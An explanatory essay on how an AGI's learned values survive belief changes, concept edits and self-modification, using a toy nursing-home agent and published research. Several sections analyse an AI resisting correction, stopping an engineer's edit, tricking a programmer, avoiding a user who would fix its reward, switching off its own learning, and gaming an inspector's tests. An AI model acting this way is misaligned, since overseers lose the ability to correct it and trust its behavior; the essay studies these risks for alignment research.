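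An early method for carrying a goal into a new model comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent starts with a model that has a limited number of possible states, and its programmers have assigned each state a utility, a number for how desirable it is. The agent then adopts a better model with different states, which have no utilities yet. De Blanc's idea is to find, for every new state, which old states it most resembles. If φ(i|x) is the probability that new state x corresponds to old state i, the new utility is the average

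U′(x) = Σᵢ φ(i|x) U(i)

The method compares the old and new models by their behavior, so the names of the states don't matter. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. That result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also make similar predictions about what the agent will see. The method combines all the differences into one number using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between probability distributions. A computer search then adjusts the translations in both directions to make that number small.

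De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to be at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The table shows the translation the search found and the resulting utilities. The last column adds a goal that de Blanc did not consider, which is to stand on the second of the old squares.

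| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to square 2 but values the middle square half as much. This is a reasonable compromise, but the old goal doesn't determine whether it is correct.

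Even in this small case, the translation loses information. If the agent translates the middle square into the old model and back, it ends up with the middle square only about 28% of the time. The search also reached different answers from different random starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a worse answer might end up with different goals.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only if the models have finitely many states and the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. The calculation also becomes impractical for large models, and a model of a nursing home would have far too many states.

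The method also can't distinguish a resident in pain from a perfect imitation that feels nothing, because it compares states by what the agent could observe and do. If the new model contained both, the method would assign them the same utility, even if the programmers had meant to value only the resident. An agent that cares about people would need help with this distinction when revising its ideas about who can suffer.

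*Model-based Utility Functions*, also from 2011, describes an agent that searches its learned model for objects matching a specification written by its programmers. When the model changes, the agent searches again, so it doesn't have to translate the old model into the new one. A specification such as "cries when hurt and calms down when comforted" would probably still work after a radical change in the AGI's theory of psychology, but it would also match a well-made doll.

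*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more recent definition, which makes it clear when no translation is possible. It describes each model as a function that turns a course of events into a list of numbers, one for each feature the model tracks. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ (psi) that turns the new model's list into the old model's for every course of events. Suppose the old model counted residents in pain, while the new one counts residents with burning pain and residents with dull pain, and nobody has both. Ψ adds the two counts, so 3 and 2 become 5. If the new model recorded only the noise level in each room, no such function would exist, because a quiet room might contain somebody in pain.

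A brain-like AGI would have another way through a crisis, because its reward code would keep running. If the code responded to raw sounds, it would still issue rewards while the AGI's concepts changed, and credit assignment would attach value to the new concepts, as it did to the noisy object going quiet. De Blanc finds goals defined by the agent's inputs unsatisfactory, because the inputs only stand in for what the designers care about. If the code depended on thought assessors trained on the old concepts, the rewards might fail to provide even this imperfect guide.

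### Why an edit to a concept spreads

The small agent stores p separately, so changing it affects nothing else. A concept such as "person" is different, because the AGI uses it to make predictions about almost everything that happens in a nursing home, such as whether a visitor will answer a question, hold a door open or complain if someone takes their chair. If the AGI no longer classed visitors as persons, it would often mispredict what they do. Its world model learns from prediction errors, so it would soon form a new concept equivalent to the old one.

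A narrower edit could avoid this. If the AGI deleted only its belief that visitors feel anything, and still believed that they think, talk and flinch, its predictions would be as good as before, so no observation would count against the edit. But the AGI would have to separate feeling from everything else it knew about people, and experiments with large language models suggest that such precise edits are difficult.

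In a language model, the same parameters usually contribute to many facts, so changing them for one fact can disturb others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, trained four models to accept false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about facts up to five links away, where two facts are linked if they mention the same thing. The models gave wrong answers to about 36% of the questions they had answered correctly before the training, over some 139,000 comparisons. Confusion between similar names explained little of this, since fewer than 1% of comparisons involved nearly identical names.

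After an edit, the models were more likely to lose a nearby fact if many other facts pointed to its answer. Editing such a well-connected fact also tended to do more damage elsewhere, though this pattern was clear in only one of the four models. "Person" would be one of the most connected concepts in an AGI's world model.

Some of the damage may be less orderly than this suggests. In the model with the clearest pattern, the error rate was 94% one link away from the edit and still 75% five links away. After a hundred simultaneous edits, the same model lost about 90% of its correct answers to questions that shared no names with the edits. The largest model lost between 9% and 77%, depending on the set of questions. Training the models to preserve their answers to a few well-connected facts reduced the errors but left most of them. Zhang and colleagues used only one training method, so other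 ways of editing might do better or worse.

Editing facts may even affect what a model seems to value. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, by changing its weights directly. After an edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics when asked about other things, and described entertainers as political figures. It also more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception. Yes-or-no tests found almost no change, because the differences showed up in longer answers.

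This comes closest to an AGI that edits a belief and finds its care for people altered, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tested 135 descriptions of how the two versions differed on questions about personality and values, and on average 41 passed. The differences were modest, and another language model summarized them as a drift in ethics, but nobody tested that summary statistically. A language model also has no separate value function, so its facts and its apparent values may be harder to separate than they would be in Byrnes's design.

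Redrawing the boundary of "person" would probably take far more than ten edits, because much of what the AGI has learned depends on it. *KLOD* (2026) proposes that each edit slightly shifts the model's other answers and that these shifts accumulate. In tests in *ManiEdit* (2026), two editing methods reduced a model's accuracy on three simple language tasks to almost zero after 100 edits, and a third did so by 500. An AGI damaged that badly would have lost basic language abilities as well as its concern for strangers.

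Some methods limit the damage. The method in *ManiEdit* kept the model close to its original accuracy after 500 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for other tasks. Between 200 and 1,000 edits, the edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 to 11.1. Both results come from the methods' developers, and a model can still predict ordinary text well after losing many facts.

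The safest approach so far may be to leave the original parameters unchanged. *MedKIT* (2026) compares ways of giving language models new medical knowledge. Methods that rewrote the model's parameters disturbed related facts and weakened its general abilities, while methods that stored the new knowledge in an added component mostly left related facts intact. An AGI could edit its concept of a person the same way, with an add-on that activated whenever it thought about a stranger. Its old understanding of strangers would remain in the original parameters, and anyone could restore that understanding by finding and removing the add-on.

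## Telling the edits apart from the outside

Suppose an inspector visits the nursing home and sees the AGI walk past a resident who is crying out. She suspects an edit but can't open the software, so she has to judge from the AGI's behavior. An unedited agent might also walk past if it were carrying somebody else, so she first checks that it was free to help. Then she has to work out which of the small agent's numbers has changed.

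### Three tests

She can check whether the agent answers an ordinary cry on the day of the edit. She can let it watch nurses comfort twenty residents and then check how it responds to another cry. She can also show it the bell that always brings a nurse who can ease the pain. The table gives the agent's choice in each test, with the value of helping or ringing in parentheses.

| Edit | Cry on the first day | Cry after watching 20 residents comforted | Bell on the first day |
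|---|---|---|---|
| None | helps (6) | helps (6) | rings (8) |
| r from 10 to 0 | helps (6) | walks on (−1.03) | rings (8) |
| k from 1 to 0 | walks on (−2) | walks on (−2) | doesn't ring (−2) |
| w from 10 to 0 | walks on (−2) | helps (5.03) | doesn't ring (−2) |
| p from 0.8 to 0.1 | walks on (−1) | walks on (−1) | rings (8) |

No two rows are the same, so the three tests together identify the edit, but she needs all three. Without the bell, she can't tell the k edit from the p edit. Without the nurses, she can't tell the k edit from the w edit, or the r edit from no edit. Without the cry on the first day, she can't tell the r edit from the p edit.

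She also has to show the agent the bell before it watches the nurses. An agent with w at 0 ignores the bell at first, but after it has seen three residents comforted, w is 2.71 and ringing is worth 0.71.

The results are harder to interpret if she doesn't know when the edit happened. If r went to 0 some weeks ago and the agent has since seen twenty residents comforted, its w is now about 1.2, so it walks past cries and ignores the bell. Watching more nurses doesn't make it respond again. An agent with k at 0 behaves the same way. An easy task can still distinguish the two for a while. If straightening a pillow takes an effort of 0.5 and has the usual 0.8 chance of bringing relief, it is worth 0.47 to the agent with r at 0 and −0.5 to the one with k at 0. Once the first agent has seen seven more residents comforted, it doesn't straighten pillows either.

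Other edits look the same as the k edit from the start. If the AGI sets both r and w to 0, or sets w to 0 and switches off learning, it fails all three tests, just as an agent with k at 0 would. It also fails them if it now classifies every resident as a doll and its reward code detects relief through thought assessors. In that case the inspector might notice other odd behavior, such as the AGI no longer expecting residents to answer its questions.

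All of these tests assume the AGI behaves as it would if nobody were watching. An AGI that understood what the inspector was doing could produce the results in whichever row of the table it wanted her to see.

### People who adjust to some changes better than others

Psychologists also have to use people's choices to infer what they have stored. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues changed either the rewards or the connections in a small artificial world and measured how well people adjusted.

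In their first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. In each game they watched two three-picture sequences, one ending in a bigger reward than the other, and said which opening picture they preferred. They then watched the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In some games the two final rewards had been swapped. In others the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. Either change meant that the other opening picture now led to the bigger reward. They then rated the opening pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

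Participants changed their preferences more when the rewards had moved than when the connections had. They still adjusted somewhat to new connections, changing their preferences more than in control games where nothing had moved, but they took longer to answer.

A learner that stores a single value for each picture would not have adjusted to either change, because it never went back to the opening pictures to update them. A learner that works through the sequence one step at a time would have adjusted equally well to both. Momennejad and colleagues explain the difference with the successor representation, a stored summary of which situations usually follow which. The value of a situation is then

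V = M·R

R lists the reward the learner expects in each situation. M is a table, and its entry for situations s and s′ is the number of times the learner expects to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less if γ is below 1. *Reward Bases* derives M by adding up the chances of being in each situation now, after one step, after two steps, and so on:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

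T contains the chances of moving from one situation to another in one step, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting situation. When a reward changes, the learner updates R, and all the values that depend on it change at once. When a connection changes, the row of M for the opening picture stays out of date until the learner starts from that picture again. Because the participants partly adjusted to the new connections, Momennejad and colleagues think people combine the successor representation with some step-by-step planning.

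A simpler explanation is that people learn about rewards faster than about connections. A second experiment tested this with 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle and chose where to go. In one condition the connections stayed the same, but a large reward appeared in a room that the participants had had little reason to visit. They adjusted about as badly as when the connections changed, although they should have adjusted well if they were merely slow to learn connections. The successor representation predicts this result because M contains almost no expected visits to a room the learner usually avoids, so a reward there adds almost nothing to V.

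A larger study did not replicate this last result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, had 520 people look for drinks in a virtual bar or cash in a virtual apartment. Participants again adjusted better to new rewards than to new connections. But they adjusted just as well when the new reward appeared in a place they had rarely visited, which the standard successor representation can't explain.

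Musial and colleagues suggest that their participants formed M early, when the task made everyone try each path once, and so expected to visit every place equally often. A model with this assumption fitted the choices somewhat better than a step-by-step planner that learns connections slowly, but they couldn't rule out the planner. The response times don't settle which model is right either. Their participants answered faster after a change in connections, whereas those in the 2017 study answered more slowly. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, add that nobody yet knows how people acquire a successor representation.

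Two explanations remained possible even after 520 people did a task designed to tell such explanations apart, so an inspector can't expect a test with a few cries in a corridor to settle what an AGI has stored. Unlike the psychologists, though, she could run each test on a fresh copy of the AGI that earlier tests hadn't changed.

### The same values from different parts

Different combinations of M and R can give exactly the same V. In the small agent, for example, perceiving relief has a reward of 10, and we can count the effort of helping as a reward of −2 at the bedside and leave out discounting. Starting at the bedside, the agent expects one visit to the bedside and 0.8 visits to relief, so V(bedside) = 1 × (−2) + 0.8 × 10 = 6.

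| | Expected visits to relief from the bedside | Reward at the bedside | Reward at relief | V(bedside) | V(relief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.8 | −2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Prediction edited | 0.1 | −2 | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Effort edited | 0.8 | −9 | 10 | −1 | 10 |

The edit to the prediction changes the world model by lowering p from 0.8 to 0.1. The other edit changes the reward code by raising c, the innate dislike of effort, from 2 to 9. Either edit leaves the agent with values of −1 and 10.

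The three tests can't distinguish these edits. Both agents walk past the cry, before and after watching the nurses, and both ring the bell, which is worth 8 to one and 1 to the other. The inspector could distinguish them by moving the bell twice as far away, which doubles the amount each agent subtracts for reaching it. Ringing is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent with the edited prediction and 10 − 18 = −8 to the agent that dislikes effort. But she has no reason to try this test unless she already suspects an edit to c.

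### Edits that no test of behavior can separate

For some pairs of edits, there is no such extra test. The proof comes from work on reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. Shaping can easily go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its goal, and it learned to circle the goal forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it in 1999. The programmer chooses a number Φ(s), called the potential, for every situation s. Moving from s to s′ then brings an extra reward of

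F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the AGI adds a rule of this kind to its reward code, with a potential of 5 at the bedside and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. When it arrives at the bedside, it gets an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5, which is 4.5 when discounted to the time of arrival. If it stays, it loses 0.5 at every step, and those discounted losses also add up to 4.5 in the long run. So it gains nothing by going back and forth to the bedside.

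In general, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s) for every plan that starts from s. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this shifts the value of every policy (a way of choosing what to do in each situation) by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An AGI that has finished learning will therefore do what it would have done without the new rule.

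But its learned values will be different. The table shows them for a simple case in which comforting a resident always brings a reward of 10, effort carries no penalty, and the episode ends when the agent comforts the resident, leaves the bedside or walks past.

| Situation and action | Final value without the new rule | Final value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: go to the bedside | 9 | 9 |
| Corridor: walk past | 0 | 0 |
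| Bedside: comfort the resident | 10 | 5 |
| Bedside: leave | 0 | −5 |

Both bedside values are 5 lower with the rule, so comforting is still better than leaving by 10.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the conditions for this result. If the task never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits. If the task ends, the potential in the final situation can't depend on the agent's last action, and programmers normally set it to 0. The extra reward must also have exactly the form above. According to the version of the theorem in *Robusta* (2021), any other form makes the agent learn the wrong policy for at least one combination of environment and original reward.

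The theorem concerns the policy an agent ends up with. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an inspector can't identify the edit by watching the agent learn either, because an edit to the learned values can produce the same learning. He compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose starting value for every action in situation s is higher by Φ(s). If the two learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their values at every step.

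For example, suppose one AGI adds the bedside rule to its reward code and starts with all its values at 0. A second AGI leaves its code alone but raises its values for both bedside actions to 5. The first time they comfort a resident, the first AGI's error is 10 − 5 − 0 = 5, and the second's is 10 − 5 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, both raise their value for comforting by 0.5, to 0.5 and 5.5. The second AGI's values stay 5 higher for every bedside action, so the difference doesn't affect which action looks better.

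Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if it depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a situation. Always choosing the action with the highest value is one such policy. The two most common methods of exploring are also advantage-based. One sometimes chooses an action at random, and the other chooses higher-valued actions more often. Two AGIs that chose in any of these ways would behave identically from the first day, even if one had edited its reward code and the other its learned values. An inspector couldn't tell them apart even with a complete record of their choices.

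Wiewiora's proof is for a learner that stores a separate number for each action in each situation, and he extends it to several related methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, which a brain-like AGI would presumably use. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict".

Byrnes's model breaks another of these conditions, because whether a thought stays depends on the sign of its valence and not only on how it compares with other thoughts. If the bedside potential were 12 instead of 5, the first AGI would end up valuing comforting at −2 and the second at 10. If they judged thoughts one at a time, the first would then reject the thought of comforting the resident and the second would accept it. The exact equivalence therefore holds for standard reinforcement learners, but with Byrnes's agent an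 observer might be able to tell the edits apart from its behavior.

Removing compassion from the code eventually shows in behavior, because helping stops being the best policy when r goes from 10 to 0. The hidden edits leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still matter while the agent is learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose starting values are too low can take exponentially long to reach its goal for the first time.

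### Mistaking value for reward

An inspector who sees the AGI hurry to a bedside might conclude that its code rewards being at a bedside, when it goes because it expects relief to follow. Programs that try to learn what people want can make the same mistake.

In reward learning, people look at pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and choose the one they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains their choices, usually by assuming that people tend to prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where only the treasure brings reward. If one clip shows the robot moving towards the treasure and another shows it moving away, neither contains any reward, so under the usual assumption people should have no preference.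 Almost anyone would choose the first, though, and the program then explains this choice by giving a reward to squares near the treasure.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value. They prove that, with enough data, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant if each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same situation, and the comparisons connect all the situations. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

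Marklund and colleagues show that a small amount of such mixing can lead to the worst possible outcome, though it might seem harmless or even useful because it rewards an agent for reaching situations that people think are promising. One of their examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often involves asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer.

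Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cure is worth 100 and a day of practice (resisting for one minute) is worth −1 because it is unpleasant. Each patient needs one day of practice and is cured the next day, and the therapist waits 98 days between patients, so the true reward averages 0.99 a day. Now suppose the learned reward for a day of practice is 5, because people know that practice leads to a cure. Curing patients then earns an average of 1.05 a day in learned reward, while repeating the one-minute exercise forever earns 5 a day. The therapist therefore never cures anyone, and the true reward is −1 a day.

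This happens when the real goal brings a large reward but can't be reached often, while a step towards it is easy to repeat and brings little real reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an example with three situations, any fixed degree of conflation causes this if the goal is rewarding and rare enough. Similarly, if people want an AI system to shut down and the learned reward also favors steps towards shutting down, the system may stay on to keep taking those steps.

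As the potential from the last section shows, adding a value to the reward is harmless if the agent loses that value again when it leaves the situation. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on programs that learn the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using this advantage as the reward preserves the best policies because it is equivalent to shaping with the value function as the potential. But in experiments, agents did badly when the learned advantage was only approximate.

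Marklund and Van Roy's proposed remedy scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the situation in which it ends, and learns the rewards and the values as two separate functions. People's expectations can then go into the value function instead of the reward function. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and in their three-situation example a slight error is enough. That example is very simple, though, and their theorem doesn't cover realistic environments. They also admit that their definition of conflation, which requires an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too strict for real cases.

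### Looking inside

An experiment with a video game shows how inspecting an agent can help explain its behavior. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb along a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward function learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Either a bad learned value for the key or a false belief about how to reach it could explain this behavior. But a video of the agent plots the learned reward during play, and the reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder. Marklund and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward function had incorporated the value of getting closer to the key.

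The reward code would be the easiest part of an AGI to inspect, because programmers wrote it and could compare it line by line with a saved copy. The comparison would reveal a change to r, k or c on the first day, and also the bedside rule that no test of behavior could detect. The learned values would also show the difference between Wiewiora's two learners, since one learner's values would be 5 higher than the other's for every action at the bedside.

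Comparing against a saved copy is less informative for the parts that learn, because w and p also change through ordinary experience. To tell learning from tampering, engineers would need a record of how each number changed, such as a log showing whether each write to memory came from the learning algorithm or from something else.

They might also find several differences and not know which had stopped the AGI from helping. They could then make copies of the AGI and restore one number in each. If the change to k alone had stopped it, the copy with k back at 1 would go to the next person who cried out. If r had been at 0 while the AGI watched twenty residents comforted, the copy with r back at 10 would still walk past the next cry, and would start helping only after seeing two more residents comforted.

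## How an agent would judge each edit in advance

The AGI can think about an edit to its social drives before making it. According to a well-known argument, it would usually decide to keep its current values.

### The argument for keeping one's values

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose an AGI wants the residents to be free of pain next year as well as today. It considers an edit that would reduce its compassion, and predicts that afterwards it would leave people in pain. It rejects the edit because that future is bad by its present values, which are the only ones it has to judge by.

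Byrnes describes a similar case in *The technical alignment problem*. An AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open her laptop. It thinks, "I'll let her reprogram me, then I won't cure cancer, so a cure becomes less likely." This thought scores badly and disappears. The next thought is to trick her and carry on working. That scores well, so the AGI starts planning how to trick her.

So far the small agent has looked only one step ahead, so it couldn't judge an edit. Suppose it can now predict the next 100 cries it will hear. Each takes the usual effort to answer, and nobody else will come if the agent doesn't. If it leaves itself unchanged, it will help every time. Each attempt is worth 6, for a total of 600. If it sets r to 0, it will stop after 14 successes. That takes about 14 / 0.8 = 17.5 attempts, which are worth 17.5 × 6 = 105. By the agent's present values, the edit is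 therefore worse by 495.

| Edit | Cries it expects to answer | Worth by its present values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 600 |
| r from 10 to 3 | 100 | 600 |
| r from 10 to 0 | about 17.5 | 105 |
| k from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w from 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p from 0.8 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore protects its reward code, because it values relief and needs the code to stay interested in relief. If it valued the reward signal instead, it would want to raise r to 1,000. But it gains nothing by raising r, because it already answers every cry. It also has no objection to cutting r to 3, because it would still answer every cry.

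The same numbers apply if an engineer is about to make the edit. Stopping her is worth 495 to the agent, and helping a resident takes an effort of only 2, so the agent would work hard to stop her.

How much the agent objects to an edit depends on how far ahead it looks. If each cry counts for 10% less than the one before, staying unchanged is worth about 60. Setting k to 0 would remove all of that value, but setting r to 0 would remove only about 10, because the neglect comes later. An agent that considered only the next 14 cries would expect to lose nothing from setting r to 0. Byrnes likewise expects agents to want to preserve their goals mainly when they care about the distant future, meaning at least weeks or months ahead.

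### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and described two kinds of agent for which the argument fails.

At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and can also choose a new policy or a new utility function for itself. The utility function gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent wants a high total, with later numbers counting for less. A realistic agent scores a choice as

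Q(a, π′) = E[u(h) + γV(h, π′)]

Here a is the action, π′ is the policy the agent will follow afterwards, and h is the history, including the agent's next observation. E is the average over the possible observations. The agent uses its current utility function, u, to evaluate the next step and everything after it, and V is the total utility of those later steps.

A hedonistic agent replaces u with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent keeps u but replaces π′ with its present policy, so it overlooks that an edit would change its behavior.

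Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens, by typing a command. The hedonistic agent types the command, since no other plan can score higher. After that, it may care only about staying switched on, or about nothing. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident. The realistic agent still wants to win and predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards, so it doesn't type the command.

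The small agent can score the future in the same three ways. In this table, it considers changing w for the next 100 cries with learning switched off, so w stays at the value the agent sets.

| Agent | w stays at 10 | w set to 0 | w set to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 600 | 0 | 79,800 |
| Ignorant | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Realistic | 600 | 0 | 600 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to protect its care and no reason to inflate it.

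According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. This follows because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so switching to a policy that would do worse after any one of them would lower its expected total utility. Since the agent is assumed to choose optimally, it would keep its old policy instead. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* had proved only that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself, leaving open what the others might do.

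The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out the chess player hacking the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, because that changes the agent's observations and not its utility function. A realistic agent is also not necessarily safe. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant that function to change as the agent learned, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

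### When the values move by themselves

In this model, one utility function fills the roles of the small agent's r, k and w. No separate reward code trains a stored value, so a new utility function affects the very next choice, with no delay like the 14 successes before the small agent stops helping. The agent in this model also can't edit its beliefs. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning algorithm is a single fixed policy that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far.

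The theorem measures every later policy against the utility function the agent started with. A brain-like AGI instead judges by its learned values and the current weights, both of which can change without anyone editing them.

Suppose an engineer sets r to 0. The small agent's w is still 10 at that point, so restoring r is worth 495 to it, and it will do so if it can. After seven successes, w is about 4.8, helping is worth 1.83, and restoring r would gain the agent only about 167 over the next 100 cries. After fourteen successes, helping is worth −0.17, and the agent no longer wants to restore r. Anyone relying on the AGI to report or undo such an edit would therefore need it to notice early.

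An edit to k or w leaves no such period. With k at 0, each act of helping is worth −2, so the agent would expect restoring k to make it waste 200 units of effort on the next 100 cries. The argument for keeping one's values then becomes a reason to stay indifferent. The same is true with w at 0. In a home with nurses, the edit to w wears off after the agent has seen three residents comforted, but an agent with foresight would expect this and have a reason to look away or switch off its own learning.

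The original agent might also switch off its learning. If it can't stop the engineer from setting r to 0, it can set the learning rate for w to 0, and then it will answer all 100 cries.

The outcome can also depend on when the agent considers the edit. If the reward code sets k to 0 whenever the battery is nearly empty, an agent with a low battery sees its compassion as a future waste of effort. If it considers deleting its compassion then, it will do so, although it would have decided against it after an hour of charging. An AGI might avoid this by refusing to edit itself when its battery is low, but it would have to adopt that rule while charged.

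Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, describes a formal agent that is closer to a brain-like AGI because it learns to predict the value of its actions. The values come from a model of what people want. To keep the agent up to date as people's wishes change, Hibbard considers having it use everyone's wishes as of a certain date and move that date forward from time to time. But the agent would choose its actions by the wishes of the date it is currently using, so it might delete the part of its definition that moves the date. The alternative is to always use people's latest wishes, which gives the agent an incentive to make people easier to please. Hibbard chooses this second design and gives a value of 0 to any action that raises the score by changing what people want. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would work, because it depends on how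 well the agent's learned model generalizes.

Designers of a brain-like AGI can't avoid the problem by setting its values at the start, since its value function begins with random numbers. Byrnes describes a "terrifying handoff" during training. At first the AGI may have bad goals, but it isn't competent enough to protect them. Later it will be competent enough, so by then it has to want people to be able to correct it. He thinks designers can't realistically make tampering impossible for a highly intelligent AGI that wants to tamper.

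### Tampering with the reward function or its input

A later paper from Everitt's group, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The first kind includes setting r to 0, manipulating the user feedback that trains a reward function, and overwriting the reward signal, which the paper counts as part of the function. Tampering with the input means changing the information the function receives about the world. An AGI whose code rewards silence would do this by unplugging its microphone.

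Changing w fits neither category, because w is outside the reward process. Changing who counts as a person could fit the second category, but only if the reward code reads learned concepts. If the code responds to raw sound, the change affects neither the function nor its input.

Tampering with the reward function can be illustrated in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also change the function by stepping on two squares, one that switches the reward for rocks between 1 and −1 and one that does the same for diamonds.

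| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it receives | makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, then collects both |
| Judges by its current reward function and foresees that a new one would change its actions | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by its current reward function and ignores that effect | lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
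| Tries to learn which reward function the user intended | goes to the user at once and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is the realistic agent from 2016 under a new name. Because it foresees the correction, it avoids it and keeps the mistake. The agent that lets the user correct it plans much as the ignorant agent did, so what looked like a defect in 2016 is now useful. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They also suggest that some versions of SARSA, a common learning algorithm, may naturally take the effect of such changes into account, while Q-learning, another common algorithm, may naturally ignore it.

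Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of judging plans by the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The small agent doesn't judge plans this way. If r is 0 and w is still 10, it would answer the next cry and favor restoring r, whereas an agent that consulted its reward function would ignore the cry and see no reason to restore r.

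The proof that a foresighted agent only wants to preserve its reward function also assumes that the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can read the code. Suppose the company will switch the AGI off tonight unless it sets r to 0. Switched off, it would answer none of the next 100 cries. With r at 0, it would answer about 17.5 of them, worth 105, so its compassion gives it a reason to delete the rule that maintains its compassion. (Setting r to 0 and then freezing w would be better still, if the company didn't check.)

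### Bad forecasts

So far the AGI has predicted the effects of each edit correctly. The effects of the r edit are the easiest to get wrong, because the agent's behavior doesn't change at first. Suppose the small agent thinks its learning rate is 0.01 when it is really 0.1. It then expects to keep helping until its 138th success, which would take more than 170 attempts. It therefore expects no loss over the next 100 cries and doesn't object to setting r to 0. The same mistake wouldn't affect its opinion of the k edit, which would stop it from helping at the next cry.

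*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the reassuring result from 2016 fails for agents with limited rationality. It covers agents that sometimes choose a worse action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world, or discount the future at the wrong rate. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right values can gradually lose them.

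The small agent could gradually stop helping through a series of small edits. First it cuts r from 10 to 5. It will still answer every cry, so by its present values it loses nothing. Once w has settled at 5, it cuts r to 3 and again loses nothing, for the same reason. After w settles at 3, each attempt to help is worth only 0.4, so answering the next 100 cries is worth 40. If the agent then sets r to 0, it will stop after two more successes, having made about 2.5 attempts worth 1 in total. It loses 39 by this last edit, whereas it would have lost 495 by setting r to 0 at the start.

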